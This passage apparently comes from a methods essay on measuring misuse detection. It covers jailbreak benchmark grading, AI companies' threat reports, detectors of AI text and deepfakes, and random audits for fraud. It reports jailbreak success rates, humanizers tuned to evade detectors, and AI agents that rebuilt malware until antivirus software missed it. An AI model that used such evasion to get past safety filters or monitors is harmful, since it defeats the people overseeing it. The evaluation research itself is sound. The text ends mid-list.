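Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, the success rate was 0%. When it answered each request 100 times, the success rate was 100% with a grader that only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% with a stricter grader, an AI model that also judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

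If the stricter grader is right, both simple approaches were far off. Asking once made the model look safe, while asking repeatedly with a lax grader made it look willing to help with anything.

Grading can also change which attack looks most dangerous. The same study compared eight attacks on three models. One attack had the highest success rate under the phrase-matching grader, at 96.0%, and the lowest under the stricter one, at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, 31 only returned the request without answering it. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 68.3% with phrase matching and 26.8% with the stricter grader.

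The stricter grader may have made mistakes too. For another attack, it reported a 37.3% success rate, while a third grader, a trained classifier, found no successes. Nguyen and colleagues had no human judgments of the individual answers to settle such disagreements. They also point out that repeated tries magnify the effect of a grader's false alarms. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of useless answers has a 63% chance of passing at least one of a hundred such answers.

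Most jailbreak research is exposed to this problem. *SoK* (2026) found that 20 of the 28 earlier works it examined judged attacks by success rate alone. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models from five developers and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because some researchers count any answer without a refusal as a success, while others count only answers that achieve the harmful purpose.

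Maple and colleagues checked their grader against human judgments of 859 answers to attacks. It passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. When choosing the grader, they preferred false alarms to misses, which is a reasonable preference for safety testing.

The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Let t be the true share of unsafe answers, a the share of safe answers that the grader flags, and b the share of unsafe answers that it misses. Then:

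Measured share = a + (1 − a − b)t

If the grader's false-alarm rate were 37.9%, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 37.9%. But the benchmark's average under attack was only 18.65%, so the grader can't have made false alarms at that rate on the benchmark. The 859 answers used to test the grader were probably harder to judge than the plain refusals that make up most of a benchmark run. Because of this selection bias, nobody can use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

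Grading errors could explain why the three models did better under attack only if the grader made different mistakes on attacked answers than on plain ones. If a and b were the same in both conditions, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. As long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, this makes the gap smaller but cannot turn a rise into a fall. Maple and colleagues think the mistakes may have differed, because the attacks often lead to answers in strange formats.

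Lax grading raises the measured success rate and missing attacks can lower it, but the two errors need not cancel out. Suppose the attacks in a collection succeed 5% of the time, and the grader also counts 10% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is 14.5%, which looks cautious because it is almost three times the true rate for the collection, but it is still far too low for private attacks if those succeed 60% of the time. A developer who tightened the grading would see the rate drop to 5% and might take this as evidence that attackers in general succeed less often than the earlier figure suggested.

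### The case for cheap samples

Public jailbreaks would make a good threat sample if most people who misuse AI models used nothing better. Creo and colleagues' chat logs suggest that many misusers rely on nothing better, and the AI companies' threat reports for 2026 give some evidence that serious misuse takes little skill.

Anthropic writes in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases include a political activist with stolen access keys and several people motivated by money. Each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that an account's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of its risk score. If unskilled people can do this much damage, a defence that stops only simple attacks may prevent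 more harm than its critics assume.

Google's reports show a similar spread of everyday use. The February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reported that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. The May edition (2026) described a shift from early experiments to use on an industrial scale. A sample of common jailbreaks is most likely to be representative of the large numbers of attackers doing routine work.

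However, an attacker's hacking skill doesn't determine the strength of the jailbreak they use. A beginner can paste in an expert's jailbreak, just as they can rent an exploit kit. Guru and colleagues classified accounts by what they did in a cyberattack, which doesn't show how many used a public jailbreak, a private one or none. Testing a filter would require knowing those proportions.

The reports also describe some attackers who are not routine. Google announced in May that it had found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group was evading antivirus software, but the case shows that adaptive attackers exist outside the laboratory and that AI has made adapting easier.

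A threat report can include only misuse that somebody noticed, so the better private jailbreaks hide their users, the rarer they will seem. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 malicious accounts, of which 800 use public jailbreaks and 200 use private ones. If it notices half of the first group and 5% of the second, it will find 400 accounts that used public jailbreaks and 10 that used private ones. Public jailbreaks would then make up 98% of the accounts it found, although their true share is 80%.

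Companies have ways of noticing misuse that don't depend on their filters. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Google's May report draws on investigations of break-ins at other organisations as well as on activity in Gemini, its AI model. Cases found through victims are especially useful because an attacker who fooled the filter may still leave traces in a victim's network. But the victim has to discover the break-in, and someone has to connect it to a particular AI model. That is difficult when attackers use several models, as a Chinese influence operator did in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

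Anthropic picks notable and novel cases to publish, so its September report should contain a larger share of sophisticated attackers than the accounts the company bans. Detection adds the opposite bias, because careless attackers are easier to catch. The published cases therefore can't establish what share of misuse is low-skilled.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study year. They think attackers moved towards riskier work, but say that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

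Even a count of zero misuse cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic's September report includes no misuse of its most capable models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). For cyberattacks, Anthropic points to the safeguards on its Mythos models, which it says greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful tasks. That may well be the reason, but the count would also be zero if attackers had beaten those safeguards unnoticed. Only a check that doesn't depend on suspicion, such as a random review of traffic, could distinguish these explanations.

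## How evasion tools on sale skew estimates of AI-content detectors

A random review can uncover missed misuse because a reviewer can recognise a request for help with a crime. It works less well for testing AI-content detectors, because a university could read a hundred randomly chosen essays and still not know how many a machine had written. Testers therefore need items whose origin they know. They make fakes themselves, run AI text through a humanizer, or collect fakes that somebody has exposed, and each method leaves out a different part of the target population.

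### From a score to a verdict

Some text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human prose. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Most detectors of synthetic images and video are also classifiers. They look for traces that a generator leaves, such as regular patterns from enlarging an image, or noise that differs between parts of a picture. Many video detectors score individual frames and average the results. Audio detectors look for similar traces in the sound wave or its frequencies.

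Whatever the method, the result is a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as AI. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations and more missed fakes. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this trade-off for three commercial detectors. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. They then set each detector's threshold to keep the share of human passages flagged (the false-positive rate) near a chosen cap. For text by Claude Opus 4, the detectors missed these shares:

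| Cap on human passages flagged | Missed by Originality.ai | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23.0% | 100% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 0.05% |

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. GPTZero gave high scores to 0.7% of the human passages, so it could meet the 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. At the 5% cap, where Originality.ai looks excellent, a university that received 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 500 students.

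Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores items at random has an AUC of 0.5.

### What the humanizer studies tested

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, chosen for their search popularity and academic relevance. All three work for Pangram, which sells one of the detectors in the table above. They sorted the tools by the quality of the tools' output and concentrated on the eight best. They used no more text for training data than a basic one-month subscription allowed. They then tested several detectors, including one they had trained on humanized text, on student essays.

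Most other studies used fewer tools. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one humanizer, StealthGPT. *Triospect* (2026), which proposes a new detection method, lists 16 commercial humanizers but uses only three to build its test set. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They used an AI model to produce three versions of each, ranging from a polished copy to a new abstract based on the article, and ran every version through the humanizer Undetectable AI.

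The table gives the results at the thresholds each study used. The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different genres and AI models, and those for Karr and colleagues cover two periods of publication.

| Study | Detector | AI text caught | Humanized text caught | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | GPTZero | 96% | 35% | 1.5% |
| Masrour and colleagues | Their own | 100% | 97% | 3.4% |
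| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 93–100% | 23–74% | 0–2.4% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 98–100% | 95–100% | 0–0.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 56–62% | 4% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 81–87% | 2–3% | 0% |

The last column for Karr and colleagues covers only abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT. Of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero flagged 9%, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI.

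Pangram caught nearly all humanized text in the second study and almost none in the third. The choice of humanizing tool may explain part of the difference. Masrour and colleagues had ranked StealthGPT among the eight tools that produced the best writing, and they trained their detector on tools from that group. They had ranked Undetectable AI among the worst, for typos and prose at an elementary-school level, and left the weaker tools out of training because including them raised false positives from about 3.5% to 6%. If Pangram's commercial detector was trained in a similar way, Jabarian and Imas tested it on the kind of tool it was trained on, while Karr and colleagues tested it on a kind that was left out. But the genres and detector versions also differed, and Undetectable AI had reached version 11 by 2026, so this explanation is only a guess.

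A product's name is also a poor guide to how well it evades detection. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard on which 11 commercial humanizers rewrote the same 33 AI texts and seven commercial detectors scored the output. The average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.96 for WriteHuman to 0.13 for Undetectable AI, which had beaten two detectors almost every time in a study published three months earlier. Testing a detector with a single humanizer could therefore produce nearly any result.

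Some of the rewritten text was also of little use. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number or name in 20% or more of the documents that contained any. A student in a hurry may not care, but a company publishing product information would. Counting such a text as a successful evasion makes the detector look worse than it is, just as counting useless answers can inflate a jailbreak's success rate.

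The threshold also complicates comparisons between detectors. Before Masrour and colleagues added humanized text to the training data, their detector caught 73% of humanized essays and flagged 0.3% of human ones. Afterwards it caught 97% and flagged 3.4%. Much of this improvement came from accepting more false positives. When they set both versions to flag 5% of human essays, the earlier version caught 95.7% of humanized essays and the later one caught 98.3%.

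Pangram writes that several of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI-generated. That choice is defensible for a product that teachers use to accuse students. But the detection rate customers get therefore depends partly on company policy, and a low rate may reflect caution as well as technical weakness.

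### Rewriting tuned in private

Anyone can buy these humanizers, so the results are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch a private one built to evade it. Masrour and colleagues built such a humanizer against their own detector and tested it with 2,000 essays. The detector still caught 93.2% of them at its normal threshold, and all of them at the threshold that flags 5% of human text.

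This result is encouraging, but the attack was fairly mild. The researchers built their rewriter from the output of commercial humanizers, so it had little chance to learn anything not already on sale. They also trained it only once, whereas a determined opponent would keep improving it. The 93.2% detection rate is for single tries. If tries were independent, someone who made ten would have about an even chance of getting a text past the detector.

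A test on human readers went further in one respect. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired five people who used AI heavily in their own writing and had them judge 300 articles, half of them by AI. For the last 60 articles, the researchers tailored the AI text to avoid the clues that these same readers had said they relied on. The results for the 30 AI articles in that set, and for 30 untailored ones by the same model, were:

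| Detector | Ordinary AI articles caught | Tailored AI articles caught |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 77% | 47% |
| Binoculars, a free detector | 73% | 7% |

The readers' majority vote did not flag any human-written article in either set. Individual readers were less reliable. One caught none of the 30 tailored articles, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written ones. The sample is also small, and a panel with a true detection rate of 90% would still catch all 30 about once in 24 tests. But the result shows that text tuned to evade one detector, in this case a group of people, can impair another, untargeted detector much more.

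Evading detectors doesn't require a skilled attacker. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages by three leading AI models. The detectors missed at most 1% of passages written from a simple request. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18% of 297 passages, and between 24% and 29% of the scientific ones. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%.

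Wang and colleagues tested a free, downloadable humanizer on passages from American government agencies. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the human originals, four of the five detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the rewritten passages. The fifth, a general-purpose model that they asked who had written the text, caught 57%. A sample of commercial tools would miss both free humanizers and imitations, but researchers can close this part of the gap because they can obtain both without dealing with criminals.

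### Older test sets and fakes in circulation

With images, audio and video, researchers have usually made the fakes themselves. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes the best-known collection, FaceForensics++, as more than 1.8 million images from over 1,000 videos, altered with four methods. Many detectors now score almost perfectly on this 2019 collection. The survey also describes WildDeepfake, a 2020 collection drawn from 707 deepfake videos found on the internet, on which detectors did worse. Researchers have therefore known for years that detectors can do worse on fakes found in circulation than on fakes made for research.

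The most thorough measurement of it, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers 2024. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, both real and fake, that people had flagged as possibly manipulated. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious media. The researchers ran three freely available detectors for each medium and compared the results with those on the older test sets. They also tested 22 commercial detectors.

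| | Average AUC of free detectors, older sets | Average AUC of free detectors, 2024 items | Accuracy of best commercial detector, 2024 items | Fakes that detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% | 77% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% | 84% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% | 71% |

The free detectors went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. The commercial ones did much better, but *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that they were markedly less accurate than their vendors advertised. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for more recent fakes, from above 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++ to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes.

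### New generators or better makers

Detectors can fail on circulating fakes even if criminals are no better than researchers at making them. Circulating fakes tend to come from newer generators than the ones in old test sets, social media platforms compress them, and users add captions and filters. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) point out in *DF26* that collections from the internet often don't record which generator made each item, so nobody can tell which of these differences caused a detector to fail.

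Shykula and colleagues designed their own test to isolate the generator:

1. They chose 271 real five-second clips of one person speaking, such as a press statement or a studio interview.
2. An AI model wrote a description of each scene.
3. They gave the same descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, though the commercial ones made no official statements because of platform rules. For the three open generators they also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip. This produced 2,420 fakes.
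4. They ran nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, without further training.

Nobody edited the clips to make them more convincing, so the makers' skill was low and constant. The detectors' AUC was still only 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces. Human viewers also did worse, catching 53% of these fakes, compared with 75% and 70% in two other recent collections.

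Newer generators can therefore account for a large drop even without a skilled maker. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors were trained on altered faces and then tested on fully synthetic scenes. But that difference also comes from technology that anyone with a subscription can use.

Results from Chandra and colleagues support this explanation. Two of the free video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, the technology behind many recent generators. After the researchers retrained the detectors on part of the 2024 collection, the difference shrank to about 5%. Much of the weakness therefore came from unfamiliarity with these clips, which developers can fix with newer training data.

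The best retrained video detector still reached only 75% accuracy. The makers' skill, the small amount of training data and the variety of the clips may each explain some of the remaining errors. None of these studies measured the effect of skill, which would require giving the same generator to people with different amounts of experience, time and money and comparing how often a detector caught their work.

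Yang and colleagues came closest to separating the causes. They made fakes with 26 methods and tested how detectors responded to lighting, head position, facial expression, and the subtitles, watermarks and beauty filters common on social media. Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ reached about 80% accuracy on the study's whole collection, 12 points more than on the real-world fakes. The makers' skill, editing on the platforms, or the decision to collect popular videos could explain the gap.

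The distinction matters because a tester can pay for access to new generators, while skilled makers who work in private are much harder to include. DF26 used paid access to commercial systems and about 440 hours of computing time on powerful chips, which is within reach of many laboratories.

### Fakes that somebody exposed

Collecting fakes from the internet avoids the problem that researchers' own fakes may be too simple, but it introduces another selection bias. A fake usually enters such a collection because somebody suspected it, so one that convinced everybody may still be circulating as a genuine recording.

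The 2024 collection has several such filters. Someone first had to flag the item. The researchers then looked for its source and for signs of AI, and excluded it if they couldn't decide whether it was real. If they couldn't trace the source of an audio recording, they called it fake only if it contained audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes the labels depend on existing detectors, and think this probably explains why commercial audio detectors did so well.

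The effect of exposure on a detection rate has a simple form. Let r be the true detection rate. Let e₁ be the chance that somebody exposes a fake which the detector catches, and e₀ the chance that somebody exposes one which it misses. Among exposed fakes:

Measured rate = r e₁ / (r e₁ + (1 − r) e₀)

In terms of odds, this is:

Measured odds = true odds × (e₁ / e₀)

The bias depends only on the ratio of the chance that people expose a fake the detector catches to the chance that they expose one it misses, however few fakes they expose. If the first chance is higher, the measured detection rate is too high.

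The best commercial audio detector caught 84% of the fakes, or 5.25 for every one it missed. If the fakes it could catch were twice as likely to enter the collection as the ones it couldn't, its true rate would be 72%. If they were four times as likely, it would be 57%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but the labelling rule for audio almost certainly made the fakes it could catch more likely to enter.

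For other media, the direction of the bias depends on whether the same fakes fool people and detectors. If people and detectors rely on unrelated faults, the estimate is not biased when people expose fakes. In the DF26 study, the fakes that were hardest for human viewers were also hard for detectors, which suggests some overlap. For text, the overlap is far from complete, since the tailored articles used by Russell and colleagues got past GPTZero more than half the time but never fooled a majority of the readers.

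Researchers can also choose samples that make detectors look worse than they are. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes Chameleon, a test set of images that had deceived people, on which leading detectors did little better than guessing. Chameleon is useful for testing detectors on the hardest images, but it underestimates their accuracy on ordinary ones. Chandra and colleagues likewise expect their collection to be harder than earlier ones, because users often submitted media that they couldn't judge themselves. Their collection may therefore leave out the crude fakes that nobody bothered to check and the excellent ones that nobody suspected. The net effect on the detection rate is unclear.

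The severity of the problem also depends on the audience. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that the deepfake election disaster many people predicted for 2024 did not happen, on the grounds that nobody documented a case in which a fake video decided a national election. A decisive fake would probably have come to light, because millions of people see an important political video, including opponents with every reason to examine it, though a perfect fake could in principle have gone undocumented. A fake voice message sent to one grandparent does not get that scrutiny.

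### When cheap tools are the right sample

A test on cheap, popular tools can be the right one if most of the target population uses them. Student essays are a good example because few students have the skill or motive to build a private humanizer, and the best-known humanizers advertise directly to them. Masrour and colleagues chose tools by search popularity, which suits this population well. They also found that two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's store of custom chatbots were humanizers.

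If popular tools account for 90% of the humanized essays at a university, and its detector catches 97.5% of those, the worst-case bounds on its overall detection rate are 88% and 98%. That range is narrow enough for most university decisions.

The university also has to know how many students use each tool. Based on the leaderboard scores, the average probability of human authorship would be 0.75 if three-quarters of them used WriteHuman and the rest used Undetectable AI, but 0.34 if the shares were reversed. The university also needs recent results, since both humanizers and detectors change between terms. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks.

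For essays, evaluators should choose the sample of innocent writing at least as carefully as the sample of humanizers. Karr and colleagues had an AI model polish abstracts that people had published. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the polished abstracts and GPTZero 38–49%, although both caught less than 5% of humanized AI text. A student who openly used AI to improve their own prose would therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who submitted AI-written work and paid to disguise it. The model was told to rewrite the prose, which goes beyond correcting grammar, and universities differ on whether they allow that. Still, a test that included only untouched human text and fully AI-written text would miss the cases most likely to cause disputes.

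Cheap tools are probably also the right population to sample for sexual deepfakes of classmates. Raza describes a wave of these deepfakes in South Korea in August 2024, which affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. Over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Teenagers are unlikely to have private tools, so secrecy among skilled attackers is a minor problem here.

Testers have almost no samples of sexual deepfakes made by peers. Raza classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 276 dealt mainly with videos of public figures and only one with sexual deepfakes made by peers. None of 13 widely used benchmarks included any such deepfakes. The keyword search used to find the papers probably missed some security research, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain. Researchers can't share these images the way they share videos of politicians,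 and they can't collect sexual images of children at all. Raza suggests partnering with platforms and victims' hotlines, which could let researchers test detectors without releasing the images.

Even a good detection rate would measure only part of the harm from sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate victims even when everyone who sees them knows they are fake. Selection by exposure also works differently here, because victims know the images are false and can report them however realistic they look. The missing cases are more likely to be those that stay in private chat groups or that victims are too ashamed to report. Raza therefore wants research to move towards helping victims and stopping the images from spreading.

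Samples of cheap tools are a poor guide to targeted impersonations of executives. In 2024 a finance employee at the engineering company Arup approved a $25 million transfer after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. A gang that expects such a sum can spend weeks preparing for one company, and has no reason to sell its method or post the result. A count of attempts would give this call the same weight as one fake voice message to a grandparent, even though the call would dominate a count of losses.

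Existing benchmarks offer little help because none of the 13 that Raza examined tests detectors on live conversations. None of the 389 papers was mainly about live conversations either. A detector that needs a complete recording can detect a fake only after the money has gone. Buying a face-swapping app and testing the company's detector on it would show how the detector handles that app, but almost nothing about how it would handle a team that had prepared for this one target.

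Published cases are no better as a sample. The Arup fraud became known because it succeeded and money was missing. If an employee grows suspicious and hangs up, the company may never record or report the attempt. Known cases may therefore include too many fakes that convinced people, whereas samples of fakes exposed on social media usually include too few.

A company worried about this threat can hire a team to impersonate its executives, with their consent, and vary the team's time and budget, as laboratories do when they test face and fingerprint systems. If a well-funded team succeeds and a poorly funded one fails, the company learns roughly how much effort its defences can withstand, but not how many gangs are willing to make that effort.

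## Random audits and weighting in fraud research

Tax offices, benefit agencies and insurers learn the truth only about the cases they check, and they mostly check suspicious ones. Suppose a tax office audits 1,000 odd-looking returns out of a million and finds fraud in 300. The fraud rate among all taxpayers is probably far lower than 30%, and the million returns probably include far more than 300 frauds. The office learns nothing from these audits about the returns that looked normal. To learn about those, it needs random audits, which check cases picked by chance.

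### Checking cases that nobody suspected

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of individual tax returns since tax year 2001, under its National Research Program. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the first sample had about 45,000 returns. From 2006 to 2015, the yearly samples had between 12,500 and 14,200. The IRS then reduced the sample size because of declining resources, and the 2021 sample had 4,000.

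The audits found a lot of misreporting on returns that an investigator might have ignored. In 2014 and 2015, about 65% of people with income from a one-person business underreported it, by an average of $13,500. Of the 1.9 million people who reported a loss or no income, about 37% belonged in a higher income group. A tax office that chose whom to audit by reported income would have overlooked many of them, because the income they reported was wrong.

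Random audits also improve targeted ones, since the IRS uses the results to update the models that select returns for ordinary audits. But they are slow, and the IRS only published its estimates for 2014–2016 in October 2022. Its latest figure for the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, is a 2024 projection of $696 billion for 2022. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, says this projection still relies on the 2014–2016 audits, adjusted for later filing patterns. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reported in mid-November 2026 that it had still not appeared.

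The tax gap includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates annual losses from fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion, using data on known and suspected fraud, the tax gap and economic activity hidden from the government. The top of that range is more than two and a half times the bottom, even after two decades of random audits.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, publishes yearly estimates of fraud and error in its payments. For the latest, its staff reviewed 13,043 randomly chosen claims, or about 0.05% of those in payment (*Background Information and Methodology Note*, 2026). They compared official records, interviewed claimants and, for means-tested benefits, asked for bank statements. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates from these reviews, and from older ones for some benefits,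 that DWP overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its spending, in the year to March 2026 (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 3.5%). A sample of one claim in 2,000 can be this precise because a random sample's error depends mainly on how many cases it contains, and hardly at all on their share of the population.

In a random sample of claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, DWP had paid the wrong amount on 24%. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims in DWP's large programme of targeted reviews were incorrect in 2024–25. That is slightly lower than the rate in the random sample, although targeted reviews should find errors more often. The years differ and the definitions may too, so this doesn't prove that the targeting failed. But without the random sample, DWP could not have known that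 a 20% hit rate was unremarkable.

The overpayment rate also depends on whether it is measured by claims or by money. DWP overpaid a third of claims for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but the overpayments made up only 10% of spending on the benefit. More than half of them were under £10 a week.

### What a random sample still leaves out

The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) notes that DWP sampled only benefits making up 91% of spending. For most of the rest, DWP reused rates from earlier years, and for benefits it had never measured, it usually used the rate for a similar benefit. Reviewers also can't see cash earnings that never reach a bank account, though DWP expects the effect to be small.

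Some people in the sample don't cooperate. DWP stops their payments, but often can't tell whether they were committing fraud or had another reason not to reply. It leaves inconclusive claims worth about £1.1 billion out of the headline figure. If all of them were fraudulent, the overpayment rate would be about 3.6% instead of 3.2%. This is the worst-case bound from the first section, and it is narrow because so few claims are missing.

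Reviewers can also misjudge cases, and random sampling does not correct those errors. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud when it suspects intent, a lower standard than a court would apply. It used to assume fraud when Universal Credit claimants failed to provide evidence, even if they later claimed again successfully. When it began checking whether returning claimants had provided the evidence, and removed the assumed fraud for those who had, its estimate for the previous year fell by £130 million.

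### Counting each case 1/p times

In a purely random audit, auditors spend most of their time on honest people. Researchers can reduce this waste by checking suspicious cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling. For instance, the first sample in the National Research Program included additional high-income returns, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program provides tax gap measure*.

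The correction is inverse-probability weighting, which the first section mentioned. If a case had a probability p of entering the sample, it counts 1/p times. Write pᵢ for the probability of case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't. Then:

Estimated number of frauds = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the sampled cases

This works because a fraudulent case with a 2% chance of selection appears in one sample out of 50, on average, and counts as 50 cases when it does. Its average contribution over many samples is therefore one.

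Suppose that an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and its software marks 1,000 of them as suspicious. The insurer audits half of the suspicious claims and 2% of the others:

| Group | Claims | Audited | p | Each counts as | Frauds found | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| Others | 9,000 | 180 | 0.02 | 50 | 9 | 450 |

The auditors found fraud in 159 of 680 claims, or 23%. With the weights, the estimate is 750 frauds in 10,000 claims, or 7.5%. The table also shows that the software marked an estimated 300 of the 750 frauds, a detection rate of 40%. The insurer could not have calculated that rate from the suspicious claims alone.

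The estimate is imprecise because more than half of it comes from nine cases. The 95% margin of error is about 285 frauds either way, so the software's detection rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 65%. Auditing additional suspicious claims would hardly help. To get the most precise estimate from 680 audits, the insurer should check about 130 suspicious claims and 550 others, which would cut the margin to about 175. But it would then expect to find only about 66 frauds instead of 159, so which claims it should audit depends on whether it wants to catch fraud or measure it.

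If the insurer never audits the other 9,000 claims, their audit probability p is zero and 1/p is undefined, so weighting cannot account for them. The insurer knows of about 300 frauds, and the unaudited claims could contain anywhere from none to 9,000 more, so the fraud rate lies between about 3% and 93%. Weighting is possible when p is very small, but it is risky, because at a p of 0.001, finding or missing a single fraud by chance would change the estimated number of frauds by 1,000.

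The IRS's newer sampling method targets audits while still giving every return some chance of selection. Since tax year 2019, the IRS has used AI models to predict how likely each return is to be wrong and by how much. According to GAO, the IRS drew two samples for 2021. For the first, of 1,500 returns, it grouped all returns by how much an audit might teach it about new or recently unseen kinds of misreporting, then drew at random from every group. The second had 2,500 returns that the models thought likely to produce a large change in tax. Only the first gives every taxpayer a chance of selection, so the second can't represent all taxpayers by itself, however many errors it finds. Because the new samples are smaller, they also include fewer returns that claim a tax credit for low earners. The programme once covered more than 2,500 of these a year, and the redesigned sample has had fewer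 than 500.

Weighting also requires knowing p, the probability that a given claim is selected, and nobody knows it when an experienced claims adjuster chooses the claims that look wrong. Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillén studied this problem in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims* (2007). A model trained only on claims that adjusters chose to audit overestimates the risk of fraud in new claims, since most new claims would never have aroused suspicion. Pinquet and colleagues used one equation for the decision to audit and another for fraud, and allowed the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. The correlation accounts for signs of fraud that adjusters notice but that aren't in the data.

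The model's results were close to those from random auditing, but they varied somewhat with the choice of variables in its equations. An insurer that can afford even a few random audits should therefore prefer them to the model, or at least use them to check it.

### Fraud that the auditor misses

Weighting corrects for cases that nobody checked, but auditors also overlook fraud in cases they do check. Let F be the probability that a return contains fraud, and D the probability that an examiner finds it if it is there. The audits reveal only the product:

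Share of returns with detected fraud = F × D

When examiners find fraud in 6% of returns, the true fraud rate, F, could be 6% if they catch all of it, 12% if they catch half, or 60% if they catch a tenth.

In *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), the economist Jonathan Feinstein proposed a way to separate fraud from its detection. He used one equation to predict violations from the taxpayer's characteristics and another to predict detection from the examiner's characteristics. If F is the probability that a return contains fraud and D is the probability that the examiner detects it when it does, the probability of detected fraud is F × D. The probability of no detected fraud is 1 − F × D, which includes both honest returns and those with fraud that the examiner missed. A computer then searches for the coefficients in both equations that make the observed results most likely.

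Suppose two examiners receive similar returns at random, and one finds fraud in 12% of them while the other finds it in 6%. Differences between the taxpayers can't explain the gap, so the second examiner must be finding half as much of the fraud as the first. Comparing them still doesn't reveal the actual fraud rate, which is 12% if the first examiner finds everything but 24% if the first examiner misses half.

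To get from such comparisons to a fraud rate, researchers have to make several assumptions:

1. Examiners don't report fraud where there is none.
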